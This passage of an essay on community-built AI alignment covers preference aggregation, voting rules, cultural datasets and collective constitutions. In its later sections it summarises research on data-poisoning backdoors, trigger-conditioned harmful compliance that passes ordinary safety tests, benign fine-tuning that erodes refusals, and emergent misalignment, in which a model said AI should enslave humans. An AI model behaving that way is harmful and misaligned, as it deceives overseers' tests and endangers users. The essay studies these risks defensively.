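Many developers skip the merging and train on every comparison. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each reply x has a single score u(x) and that people prefer x to y with probability e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)). The model treats disagreement as random error around scores that everyone shares.

Contributors often really do disagree, and the training data leaves out the reason, such as who the rater was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that preference training then ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a reply to one of the alternatives.

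*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the trained scores rank replies by their actual average win rates. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

In the morphine example, each reply takes part in 18 comparisons. The refusal wins 6 + 4 = 10 of them, the warning wins 3 + 7 = 10, and plain help wins 5 + 2 = 7, so the refusal and the warning get equal scores. Because a single scale of scores cannot represent a cycle, the trained model would predict that people prefer the refusal to plain help 61 per cent of the time, when in fact they prefer plain help 56 per cent of the time.

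Halpern and colleagues also discuss two other methods. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a reply beats. A maximal lottery instead gives each reply a probability, chosen so that no alternative would be preferred to the lottery on average. The four methods give different results for the same nine people:

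| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Refusal wins |
| Training on every vote (Borda) | Refusal and warning tie |
| Training on majority choices (Copeland) | All three tie |
| Maximal lottery | Refusal 5/9, plain help 3/9, warning 1/9 |

The lottery reflects the disagreement most faithfully, but it is the worst for value coherence because the woman's answer would depend on chance.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result can also depend on which pairs people compare. If the project never asks the nine raters to compare the refusal with plain help, the refusal comes top. If they never compare the warning with the refusal, the warning comes top, and if they never compare plain help with the warning, plain help comes top. Whoever chooses the comparisons could make any of the three replies win without changing anyone's opinion.

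The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a separate score for every reply. A real reward model has to generalise from one text to another, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further exception, which is that training picks the reply that beats all the others, when there is one, if only one person labels each comparison. It also cites a finding that cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if people's preferences are unrestricted.

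*Differential Voting* (2026) reports that different training objectives reproduce different classical voting rules. A project may therefore adopt a voting rule without noticing, through technical choices that nobody discussed as a question of values. The paper proposes that developers choose the rule openly.

Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. The researchers proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit of each answer from such comparisons alone.

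### How some contributors get extra weight

All these methods count rankings, and OpenAssistant's heavy users submitted far more than other volunteers. Suppose one of the three people who put the warning first also ranks the replies to two similar requests, and the developers pool all 11 rankings. The Borda totals become 14 for the warning, 10 for the refusal and 9 for plain help.

With ranked pairs, the change is larger. The warning now beats plain help by 9 to 2, plain help beats the refusal by 7 to 4, and the refusal beats the warning by only 6 to 5. The method skips the last result, so one person's two extra rankings move the refusal from first place to last. A project can prevent this by giving every person the same total weight, but this requires recording who made each ranking.

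Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. In the original group of nine, the refusal and the warning tie on the Borda count. One of the four people who want a refusal could break the tie by dishonestly ranking the warning last. OpenAssistant told raters to ignore their personal beliefs, but it could hardly detect a rater who misreported preferences carefully.

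People who write replies also have influence. Suppose someone submits a reworded copy of the plain reply, and everybody ranks the copy just below the original. The warning easily beats both versions and now wins 17 of its 27 comparisons, while the refusal wins 14. The warning comes first although no one has changed their mind. The refusal would still win under ranked pairs, which Tideman introduced in an article about protecting elections from near-identical candidates.

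Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which is a practical problem for preference training. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others. But developers then have to define resemblance, and a program may rate two replies as very similar if they differ only in that one includes a warning.

### Answers that nobody ranks

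Many contributions, such as InstructLab's seed examples and Aya's answers, never compete in a ranking. Supervised fine-tuning treats every such example as correct.

If the examples conflict, training pushes the model to give each answer as often as it appears in the data. Suppose six of ten examples tell families to be open about a terminal diagnosis, and four tell them to conceal it. If the question is always the same, a model that has learned the data well gives the first answer with a probability of about 0.6. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism, though here nobody has chosen it. If developers make the model always give its likeliest answer, it always gives the larger group's answer.

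*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) reports an experiment with conflicting examples. The data included 366 multiple-choice questions in Indonesian, with five people's votes on each. The researchers turned every vote into a separate training example, so the same question could appear with different answers. The resulting model had an accuracy of 0.689, compared with 0.651 for one trained only on the majority's answers. Contradictory examples can therefore help a model, at least when the test has fixed options. But the accuracy score does not show whether the model would give the same answer to a reworded question.

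OpenAssistant's rankings could remove some of the conflict, but the settings for the Falcon model trained on mixed datasets kept the two highest-ranked replies. In the morphine example, the ranked pairs method would put the refusal and the warning in the top two places, so the model would learn both to refuse the woman's request and to help with it.

Removing disputed material from training data can make fine-tuning less effective at reducing toxicity. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters and measured how much each reduced a model's toxicity score. Keeping every rating reduced the score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, choosing a rating at random by 0.146, and requiring full consensus by only 0.039.

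This counts against exclusion, though not decisively. Requiring consensus probably leaves fewer examples to learn from, which could explain part of the gap. Most people also want less toxicity, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases in which raters want opposite things. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, focuses more on who loses when projects settle subjective questions by majority vote, and finds that the result typically reflects a Western, white and male perspective.

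### What people in different countries prefer

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, held by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own opening requests and rated up to four replies from different models on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers asked them to hold some conversations about their values and some about subjects that divide their community.

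The models' ranking depended on who was rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Participants chose which subjects to ask about, so some of these shifts may reflect what they asked. But people still disagreed about the replies to almost identical questions, such as whether God exists.

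Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the whole American sample's average rating was at least as good as when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A project that checks only average satisfaction would miss this. No model could please most people either, since even the most popular one had only a 45 per cent chance of being an American participant's first choice out of four.

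This is strong evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence that cultures' moral norms conflict. All the participants were English-speaking paid workers, and their ratings also reflected length, formatting and dislike of refusals. The evidence is still relevant to a project with three raters per message, because Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

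Contributors also cannot vote for a reply that nobody has proposed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents the research behind the Community Alignment dataset, describes a survey of 15,000 people in the dataset's five countries. For each of 20 everyday requests, each person chose among a model's default reply and three replies that the researchers had selected to express different values. The replies differed, for example, in whether they leaned towards religion and tradition or towards secular reasoning.

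People within every country disagreed widely, but the 21 language models tested did not. The models' English replies were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply, so raters who wanted one usually could not vote for it.

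As a remedy, the researchers asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, and 60 per cent of the sets then included a traditional reply. Models trained on choices among such replies beat the original models about 70 to 90 per cent of the time at expressing a chosen value, while models trained on choices among the usual replies did little better than chance. Another model made these choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from such training but not how satisfied people would be.

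The organisers used this method for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can try different voting rules on the same disagreements. OpenAssistant needed the method less because people wrote most of its replies, but its volunteers could still leave out views that few of them held.

### Local harms

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere (2024) tested whether one model could learn norms from several cultures. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful requests. The writers labelled 66 per cent of these as global harms, which people everywhere would recognise, and 34 per cent as local harms, which require cultural or historical knowledge to recognise. One writer asked in Filipino why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine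 education system has left out, should not be educated.

The researchers expanded a sample of these requests with a language model, and two models answered them. GPT-4 chose the better of each pair of answers. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Aya model on the results, with safety examples making up 15 per cent of the data, and tested it in six languages. With supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, the share of harmful answers was as follows:

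| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to local requests | Harmful answers to global requests |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

The model trained only on local harms did best on both kinds of request. This suggests that contributors to a community model who describe harms specific to their own culture can make it safer for others too. The exception was French, where harmful answers became less common overall but more common for local requests. The researchers could not explain this.

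The study doesn't settle whose norms should prevail, because it never brought the contributors' norms into conflict. Each writer described harms in one language, and nobody asked Hindi and French speakers to judge the same answer. GPT-4 stood in for people in deciding which answers were better in every language, and it was more lenient than native speakers. In a sample from the model trained on both kinds of harm, native speakers called 30.5 per cent of the answers harmful, compared with 14.4 per cent for GPT-4.

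### Agreeing on principles first

Contributors can also vote on general principles before anyone judges particular answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this with the American public. They built on Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the better of two answers according to a list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on those choices.

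*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 adults, roughly representative of the United States in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

To choose among the statements, they sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree by the corresponding probability for the other group. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, which it could reach with roughly 85 per cent support in both groups. With unanimous support in one group and 70 per cent in the other, it would score 0.70 and fail. This protects a minority group better than a simple majority does, but it also leaves out divisive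 statements, much as InstructLab's ban on contested topics does.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's emphasized impartiality and access for disabled people more. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

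*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that drafting a constitution this way is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose also govern the rest. The organisers' multiplication rule partly answers this objection, since a large group cannot outvote a small one by numbers alone, but it does not protect people who disagree with the rest of their own group.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when two accepted principles conflict. The hospice nurse and the doctor could both vote for honesty and kindness and still disagree about whether to tell a dying woman her diagnosis. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

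*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. A community could mark candour about a diagnosis as contested. That would be more honest than pretending everyone agrees, but the community would still need a rule for what the model should tell the family.

### What would settle it

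None of these studies directly compared voting, written principles and the exclusion of disputed material. A fair test would train three versions of the same base model, with the same group of contributors and the same amount of data. One version would learn from the contributors' votes on answers, one from principles they had agreed on, and one only from material that nobody disputed.

Testers would then need contested cases in several wordings and languages, such as the morphine request and the two siblings' questions. For each case, they would record which norm the answer followed and whether that norm stayed the same across versions. Community Alignment already has requests with many raters, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) turned the 75 clauses of the public constitution into 3,000 test questions, 40 for each clause. It used those questions to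 rank models, but testers could also check whether a single model follows a clause in all 40. People from the communities concerned should judge at least a sample of the answers, given how much harm GPT-4 missed in the Aya study.

Testers should also repeat the training with different raters from the same community. If the version trained on votes changed its norm about morphine each time, its consistency within one release would be partly luck. If the version trained on principles was steady except where two principles conflicted, the community would need to write rules for those conflicts. Exclusion would look best if its version was the steadiest on the subjects its contributors had left out, but the norms on those subjects would then come from the base model or the teacher. Testers would also have to ask the contributors, including those who had lost the votes, whether they could accept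 the answers, because a model that refused every difficult request would be perfectly consistent too.

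## Whether review can recognise a harmful contribution

Votes and written principles can settle an open disagreement only if people can tell what a contribution will teach the model. If a volunteer adds a racist joke to a shared dataset, almost any reviewer will delete it. The seller of fake cures is harder to catch, because the submission looks like ordinary advice. A retired programmer might also contribute old code that runs, without realising that it has security holes. Training on that code could change how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to programming.

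Reviewers and filters, including OpenAssistant's volunteers and InstructLab's scan, mostly check for trolling like the joke. Open projects attract enough trolls to make these checks worthwhile, but the seller's and the programmer's contributions would pass them.

### Content that looks bad

Automatic filters can miss even obvious harm. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran several moderation tools on 100 harmful requests and their harmful answers. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. Detoxify, a toxicity detector, flagged 6 per cent of the requests and 27 per cent of the answers. When the researchers submitted all 100 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the service's filter blocked none of them.

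A better filter could have caught these answers. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to grade them against a list of prohibited uses, and it gave all 100 the worst possible score. Communities in 2026 have much stronger models, so they can probably catch most content that is harmful on its face.

The same researchers then wrote ten examples with no toxic or sensitive wording. Neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, because no example contained anything harmful when judged on its own. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 87.3 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. The ten examples were the whole training set, so they had far more influence than they would in a large community dataset. When the researchers added ten examples of safe behaviour, the figure fell to 13.0 per cent.

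### How few poisoned documents an attack needs

There is strong evidence that a project with a very large dataset cannot rely on honest contributions to dilute the malicious ones. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from AI) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text and trained each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times.

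The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the text for a 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-weight one.

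These main experiments were on pre-training, which community projects usually leave to others. Gibberish is also a narrow effect that any user would notice. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

A smaller set of experiments comes closer to a community project. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model. Researchers had planted hidden behaviour through instruction data in 2023, in one case with as few as 100 examples, but had not tested how the amount of clean data affected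 the result.

When researchers continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before defenders can inspect the data and the model.

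Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their material into the training data, more than the number of examples they need. That is reassuring for a company that controls its own data, but much less so for a community project that invites strangers to add material.

### What a reviewer would find in a large dataset

Suppose that 250 of the 161,443 messages in OpenAssistant's first dataset are harmful, and a reviewer reads 1,000 messages chosen at random. The number 250 comes from the pre-training study and is only illustrative, since a chat message is usually much shorter than the documents in that study.

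The reviewer reads about 0.62 per cent of the dataset, so each harmful message has a 99.38 per cent chance of staying unread. The chance that all 250 stay unread is roughly 0.9938 to the power of 250, or 21 per cent. The reviewer therefore has about a 79 per cent chance of reading at least one.

A reviewer can read a harmful message without recognising it. If the reviewer has only a one in ten chance of spotting each one, because they look like ordinary advice, the chance of recognising at least one falls to about 14 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, that reviewer would need to read about 19,200 messages, compared with about 1,900 for a reviewer who never missed one.

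Review is less likely to catch an attack as the dataset grows. If the dataset becomes ten times larger and the attacker still needs only 250 messages, the same reviewer reading 1,000 messages has about a 1.5 per cent chance of recognising one of the attacker's.

Reading every message would not solve the problem either. A reviewer who spots a tenth of the harmful messages would remove about 25 and leave 225. OpenAssistant wanted three reviews of each message. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-ten chance of spotting a harmful message, and a single objection were enough to remove it, about 182 would still remain. Reviewers would probably miss the same well-disguised messages, so the number could be higher. Reviewers who know the subject would therefore help more than additional reviewers, since an oncologist, for example, would recognise a fake cancer cure far more often than one time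 in ten.

Kilcher and colleagues report that OpenAssistant faced spam, trolling and answers that users may have produced with automated tools, but they do not describe a coordinated attempt to plant hidden behaviour. It is unclear whether anyone has carried out such an attack on a crowdsourced fine-tuning project, and a successful one might never be discovered. Souly and colleagues note that poisoning through fine-tuning data has been studied less as a practical threat than poisoning through the public web. The laboratory evidence that it could work is much stronger than the evidence of how often anyone tries it.

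### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

A project could keep out every attacker and still make its model less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers with the worst grade:

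| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers offer two explanations. The model may partly forget its earlier safety training while it learns something else, or examples in which the user always gets help may teach it to help with everything. A reviewer could read each example in Alpaca and find no reason to reject it, because the harm comes from the collection as a whole and from how developers train on it. Larger learning rates (bigger adjustments to the weights at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safety worse.

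Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others. A project that tested only whether its model still refused to write hate speech could therefore miss most of the damage.

Adding refusal examples to Alpaca only partly helped. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000, it was 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

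These are old models, and current ones may keep their refusals better. The problem also arises only with a model that already has safety training. It can occur when someone fine-tunes a chat model at home and shares the adapter, but a project that starts from a raw base model has no refusals to weaken at first.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a stranger effect of fine-tuning on a model's conduct, which they first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes, with no comment or warning about them. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

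They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that one user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. On eight selected questions, another copy of GPT-4o judged 20 per cent of its answers misaligned, and none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

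Unlike a model that has lost its refusals, this one usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A standard test of dangerous requests might therefore show little wrong.

The comparison models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers concluded that the intention an answer appears to express matters more than its content. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because two contributions with identical code could have very different effects depending on a sentence in the request.

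Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports also led to misalignment, at rates of up to 40 per cent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the model's misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent. Most of the datasets in this research were at least partly synthetic, and it is less clear how often mistakes that people make naturally would have the same effect. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on incorrect answers written by people became broadly misaligned but also much less coherent.

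Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In most cases, stopping training early prevented it while preserving over 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the intended task. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about early stopping, because in their experiments the model was still getting better at the task when misalignment appeared. The results are compatible, since a project could still stop early if it accepted somewhat worse performance on the task.

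*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could switch the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and reports that researchers still dispute the cause.

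On balance, the effect is real but hard to predict, and a figure such as 20 per cent comes from testing one model on a few questions. A community should test for the effect without assuming that every careless contribution will cause it.

It makes a large difference whether people add to a shared dataset or train their own adapters. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75 per cent of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. The retired programmer's code would fall far below that share of a large, varied dataset, but it could be all of the training data for an adapter trained at home. Dilution therefore seems to protect a shared dataset fairly well against this kind of accident, although it offered almost no protection against the deliberate backdoors.

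### Knowing who contributed what

If reviewers cannot judge a contribution by reading it, they might judge the contributor instead. OpenAssistant's points and Trollboard were a simple reputation system. But someone who wants to plant a few hundred harmful messages can first earn the community's trust by writing good ones. This approach also doesn't help reviewers assess the hospice nurse, who has one valuable thing to contribute but no reputation.

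A patient attacker could also submit many messages without standing out. OpenAssistant's volunteers averaged about 11 messages each, so 250 messages equal the output of about 22 ordinary volunteers, but that many would not look unusual from one of the project's heavy users.

Checking contributors' reputations doesn't protect against honest contributions with bad side effects. The retired programmer may be one of the most trusted people in the project, so reviewers would probably read the code less carefully.

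Provenance records, which show who submitted each item and when, make finding one harmful message much more useful, although they do not show whether a message is harmful. A reviewer who recognises a single advertisement for a fake cure can look up everything else from that account, which may expose the other 249. An attacker can reduce the number exposed by using many accounts, but has to create them and keep them from resembling one another.

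Deleting the messages also does not repair a model that has already learned from them. The maintainers would have to retrain the model without those messages, which is practical only if they have kept the records and the data and can afford another run.

### Training with and without a contribution

The most direct way to learn what a contribution does is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare their behaviour. This can reveal unintended side effects that no one would notice by reading the data. A project that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after training it on Alpaca would have seen the rate of harmful responses rise from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

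The questions have to go well beyond the contribution's subject. InstructLab's before-and-after comparison covered only the skill the contributor was adding. The retired programmer would have shown that the model wrote better code, but the comparison would not have included questions about husbands or ruling the world.

The main difficulty with testing each contribution separately is the amount of training required. A project with 1,000 contributions would need 1,000 extra training runs. Most contributions would also have effects too small to detect. On a test of 330 questions, a change of one percentage point is about three answers, and repeating the same training could easily change that many.

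Maintainers could test contributions in large groups instead. If a group makes the model worse, they divide it in half, test both halves, and continue with the one that causes the problem. Finding one harmful contribution among 1,024 takes ten rounds of division. But the method assumes that a harmful contribution causes damage on its own. In the pre-training study, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. If a division put 125 in each half, both halves might look clean, and the maintainers could wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke. A problem with refusals that came from the whole collection could also disappear when they split the data.

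A hidden trigger defeats the comparison more completely. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. On their ordinary test, 4.2 per cent of its answers were fully harmful, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, so a maintainer who didn't know the trigger would have approved the model. With the trigger, 63.3 per cent of its answers were fully harmful.

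Testing is therefore useful against accidents but weak against deliberate attacks. Projects can test with fewer resources by checking the model at several points during a training run they had already planned, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends. These checks will not identify which contribution caused the harm, but they may help the maintainers decide when to stop training.

### What open training networks check

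Some projects let strangers contribute computing power over the internet. Because they cannot trust any contributor, these projects have built the most developed checks on strangers' contributions, which run automatically on every contribution or on a constantly changing sample.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Contributors' computers ran the current model on mathematics and programming problems and sent back its attempts (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Trusted computers checked the attempts and did the training.

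The checks concern whether the contributor did the work honestly:

- A cryptographic record of the model's internal calculations shows whether the contributor ran the correct weights. A validator can check it up to 100 times faster than the contributor produced the text.
- Tests on the probabilities of the words look for text from a cheaper model, and for answers that a contributor cut short to save money.
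- A fixed formula assigns the problems, so contributors cannot pick easy ones.
- Further checks confirm that reported scores fall within the permitted range and that the training software can read the file.

If a file fails, the network rejects it, penalises the contributor and removes the machine. A ledger keeps a signed record of what each contributor has done.

These checks make it hard for a contributor to slip in opinions, because the shared model has to write the text. But they work partly because contributors decide so little. Prime Intellect chose the starting model and the 285,000 problems, and an answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with an adjustment for length. Neither the problems nor the scoring tested whether the model treats people well, and contributors could not teach INTELLECT-2 how to speak to a dying patient by lending it computing power. Contributors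 also generated the four million reasoning examples in SYNTHETIC-2, which Prime Intellect released in July 2025, but they did so with a shared model and did not decide what it should say.

The Templar network gives contributors more freedom, letting them train on their own machines and submit changes to the weights. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Templar's checking system, Gauntlet, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Anyone could join without approval, and the network paid contributors in tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger).

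Gauntlet uses a cheap version of testing a model with and without a contribution. A validator measures the model's loss, or error in predicting text, on a random sample. It then applies a small version of the contributor's change and measures the loss again:

score = loss before the change − loss after the change

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the contribution scores 0.002. Scores vary widely between rounds, so Gauntlet ranks the contributors it has tested and keeps a running rating for each. It also assigns each contributor specific text to train on. A contributor's changes should reduce the loss on that text more than on other text, and if they repeatedly fail to, the contributor has probably copied someone else's work. In each round, Gauntlet combined the changes from the 15 highest-rated contributors and scaled them so that no contributor could dominate by sending a very large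 one.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious contributors could still escape detection, and that one bad contribution could get in before the rating falls. A more basic limitation for values is that the score measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text, which includes both kind and cruel advice. If advice about terminal diagnoses made up one token in 100,000, a change that raised the loss on that advice by 10 units per token would raise the average loss by only 0.0001. A contribution that would otherwise have scored 0.002 would still score 0.0019 and earn its reward.

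The team later used Gauntlet for a much larger model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 contributors took part in pre-training, the stage that supplies most of a model's abilities, with an average of 16.9 included in each round. The finished base model scored about as well as Llama-2-70B on several standard tests. But the team kept control of fine-tuning, the stage that most directly shapes conduct, and did it away from the network on 14.8 billion tokens of material it had selected. It then tested the chat model on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but the published results include no test of refusals or moral advice.

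A community could adapt Gauntlet's method to values. The validator could replace web text with good answers to hard cases and score each contribution by whether it made those answers more probable. The hospice nurse and the doctor would first have to agree on the answers, and the maintainers would have to keep some of them secret so that contributors couldn't train on the test. The check would enforce norms that the community had already chosen, but it would still miss a backdoor unless one of the test questions contained the trigger.

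Contributors have the most influence over a model's conduct through Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, which opened to everyone in August 2025. Prime Intellect defines an environment as a set of tasks with the software to run them and rules for scoring the results, so its author decides what counts as success. The nurse could write one that rewards a model for telling patients the truth, and the doctor could write one that rewards it for protecting them from bad news. Because reinforcement learning applies the scoring rules to every attempt, one environment could influence a model more than many separate examples.

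Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports more than 400 environments and tests after two months, many of which the company had attracted with payments. In November 2025, the company announced INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion weights, which it had trained using environments from its Environments Hub. In the Hub's launch announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), the company asked for work on programming, research and creative writing, and described no review of the norms that a scoring rule expresses. By October 2026 it was concentrating on software agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote the company's coding assistant, with checks for correctness and speed.

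Environments are easier to review than large datasets in one respect, because a scoring rule is usually much shorter than the thousands of answers it will score, so a reviewer can read all of it. Reviewers are unlikely to disagree about a rule that gives points for correct sums. But if the rule uses another language model to score answers for compassion, the reviewer also has to find out what kinds of answers that model scores as compassionate.

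## Whether synthetic data filters or spreads contributors' values

For every skill the public contributed to InstructLab, a teacher language model wrote new examples from the contributor's seed examples and then graded them, so most of the text that shaped the finished model came from the teacher. Using one teacher could help with uneven contributions, because it would apply the same standard to all of them. But the teacher could also repeat a contributor's slant in thousands of examples and add its own.

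### How LAB turns seeds into training data

Sudalairaj and colleagues' LAB method sorts training material into a tree with three branches. The knowledge branch holds documents such as textbooks and manuals, with a few sample questions about each subject. The foundational skills branch covers mathematics, coding, language and reasoning, and draws on public datasets. The compositional skills branch covers tasks that combine knowledge and foundational skills. For example, to write a company-wide email about last quarter's results, a model has to understand finance, do arithmetic and write formally.

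Earlier methods picked seed examples at random from the whole pool. Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that this shows the teacher roughly an average of all the seeds, so it keeps writing its usual sort of examples and underrepresents unusual tasks. LAB goes through the tree one leaf at a time and shows the teacher only that leaf's seeds.

This preserves rare skills, but also contradictions between contributors. If the hospice nurse and the doctor put conflicting examples about terminal diagnoses in different leaves, the teacher model never receives them together. It generates many new examples of each, and the model being trained learns from both.

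For skills, the teacher writes questions, screens them, writes answers and grades each question-answer pair. The screening removes, among others, questions that a language model could not answer. The teacher has separate instructions for answering creative tasks, such as role-play, and tasks that need precision, such as science. A grade of 1 means the answer is wrong, irrelevant, incomplete or unsafe, a 2 means it is correct but brief, and a 3 means it is correct, detailed and well written.

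The instructions for writing questions are the same for every leaf. They include "Always generate safe and respectful content" and forbid anything "harmful, abusive, or offensive". Nearly everyone would accept these rules, but they don't help with questions on which respectful people disagree.

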